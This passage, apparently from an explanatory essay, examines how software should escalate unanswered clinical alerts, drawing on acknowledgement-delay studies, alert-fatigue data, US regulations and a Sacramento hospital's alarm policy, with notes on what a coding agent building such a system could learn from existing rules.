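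*Distribution and Hospital Information System Acknowledgment Timeliness of Critical Value Reports* found that 5.43% of urgent laboratory results at one large hospital had no recorded acknowledgement within 15 minutes, and 1% had none for more than an hour. The emergency department missed the 15-minute limit at the highest rate, 9.53%, perhaps because its staff were busy with other emergencies. Staff may also have acted on some results before recording that they had seen them.

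This gives a rough check on the earlier guesses that the clinic's nurse would miss somewhere between one message in 10,000 and one in 20. If 5.43% of the clinic's 900 urgent messages a year went unacknowledged for 15 minutes, the program would have to escalate about 49 times a year. Patients' texts differ from laboratory results, but a rate near one in 20 now looks more plausible than one in 10,000.

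### When staff receive too many alerts

Escalation produces extra alerts, and staff who already receive too many may ignore them, a problem known as alert fatigue. AHRQ PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019) reports that monitors in 66 intensive care beds produced more than 2 million alerts in one month. It equates this to 187 warnings per patient per day, but 2 million alerts would be about 1,000 per bed per day. The lower figure may count only some alerts, such as audible ones.

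Clinicians generally override the vast majority of warnings in software for ordering drugs and tests, including many about severe harm. AHRQ PSNet cites a 2011 Boston Globe investigation that attributed more than 200 deaths over five years to failures to heed monitor alarms properly. However, few studies directly measure harm from alert fatigue, and an alarm may also go unanswered because no nurse was close enough to hear it.

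Escalation can send too many alerts to the person at the next level. Suppose each of the Sacramento hospital's 48 heart patients triggers ten red alerts in an eight-hour shift, and nurses fail to accept one in ten in time. A single assistant manager covering both units would then receive 48 escalated alerts, or one every ten minutes. These rates are invented, but one manager told the inspectors that she received "a lot of alerts in the midst of doing other stuff".

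The example clinic would escalate 49 messages a year, only about one a week, so alert fatigue is a weak reason to omit the timeout. But if the classifier flagged 729 of every 1,000 messages, as Basu and colleagues' screening set-up did, the same rate of unanswered texts would produce about 700 escalations a year. The nurse would probably also start ignoring more texts, which would raise that number further. Even then, reducing the false alarms would be better than removing the escalation path.

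Ranking alerts by severity and interrupting staff only for the most serious, as is commonly proposed, can fail when an important alarm is ranked too low. This happened in the 911 outage, where Intrado's software ranked its alarms. It is safer to treat a new kind of alarm as serious until somebody has established that it is harmless. This causes more interruptions at first, but staff notice a ranking that is too high and can correct it, whereas they may never notice one that is too low.

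Removing unnecessary alerts is difficult too. AHRQ PSNet reports that software developers have been reluctant to remove them because they might be liable if a patient was harmed without a warning. A Veterans Affairs programme that redesigned alerts and trained doctors to manage them achieved a small but meaningful reduction. The Sacramento hospital stopped sending some bed-exit alarms to nurses' phones in September 2018. It counted how many alarms the phones received but not how many the nurses missed, so it could not tell whether the change had made patients safer.

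### Rules that already exist outside the prompt

Someone who asks a model for hospital alerting software may not mention unanswered alarms, but regulators and hospitals often have rules about them. US federal rules require a laboratory to immediately alert whoever ordered a test if the result indicates an imminent threat to life. Federal standards also require hospitals to have enough nurses and supervisors that a registered nurse is immediately available to any patient who needs one.

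The Joint Commission, which accredited the Sacramento hospital, had also set goals for alarms. From 2014, hospitals had to identify their most important alarm signals, partly by considering the risk to patients if nobody responded. From 2016, they also had to teach staff how their alarm systems worked.

The hospital's own policy was more detailed. It specified who should receive an unacknowledged red alert, required an immediate response, and required staff to test the phones at the start of each shift. A coding agent with access to this policy could have found most of the escalation path there without asking anyone.

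The policy did not fully match practice on the units. Under the policy, unacknowledged red alerts went only to the assistant manager or charge nurse, but one nurse told the inspectors that they also went to a partner nurse after 60 seconds. The policy also depended on assistant managers handing over the phone when they left the unit. An agent working only from the policy could have built an escalation path to someone who was in a meeting.

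Other hospitals may have no policy for an agent to find. *The rules of actionable reporting* describes a poll of 96 delegates at a European radiology congress in 2026, in which 45% said they had no formal policy for alerting the doctor who had requested a scan. The sample is small and may not represent radiologists in general. In *The frequency of missed test results and associated treatment delays*, the proposal for managing test results that clinicians rated highest was a standard procedure for results that arrive when the clinician who ordered the test is away.

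Software can also check that the people named in a policy are available. At the start of each shift, the program could send everyone on the escalation list a test alert to acknowledge. If someone did not respond, it would notify a manager, who could name a replacement before the first real alert. In Sacramento, this test would probably have revealed that one of the four phones on the list was not in use. It would not have detected that an assistant manager left for a meeting an hour later, so the program should also let staff hand over their place on the list during a shift.
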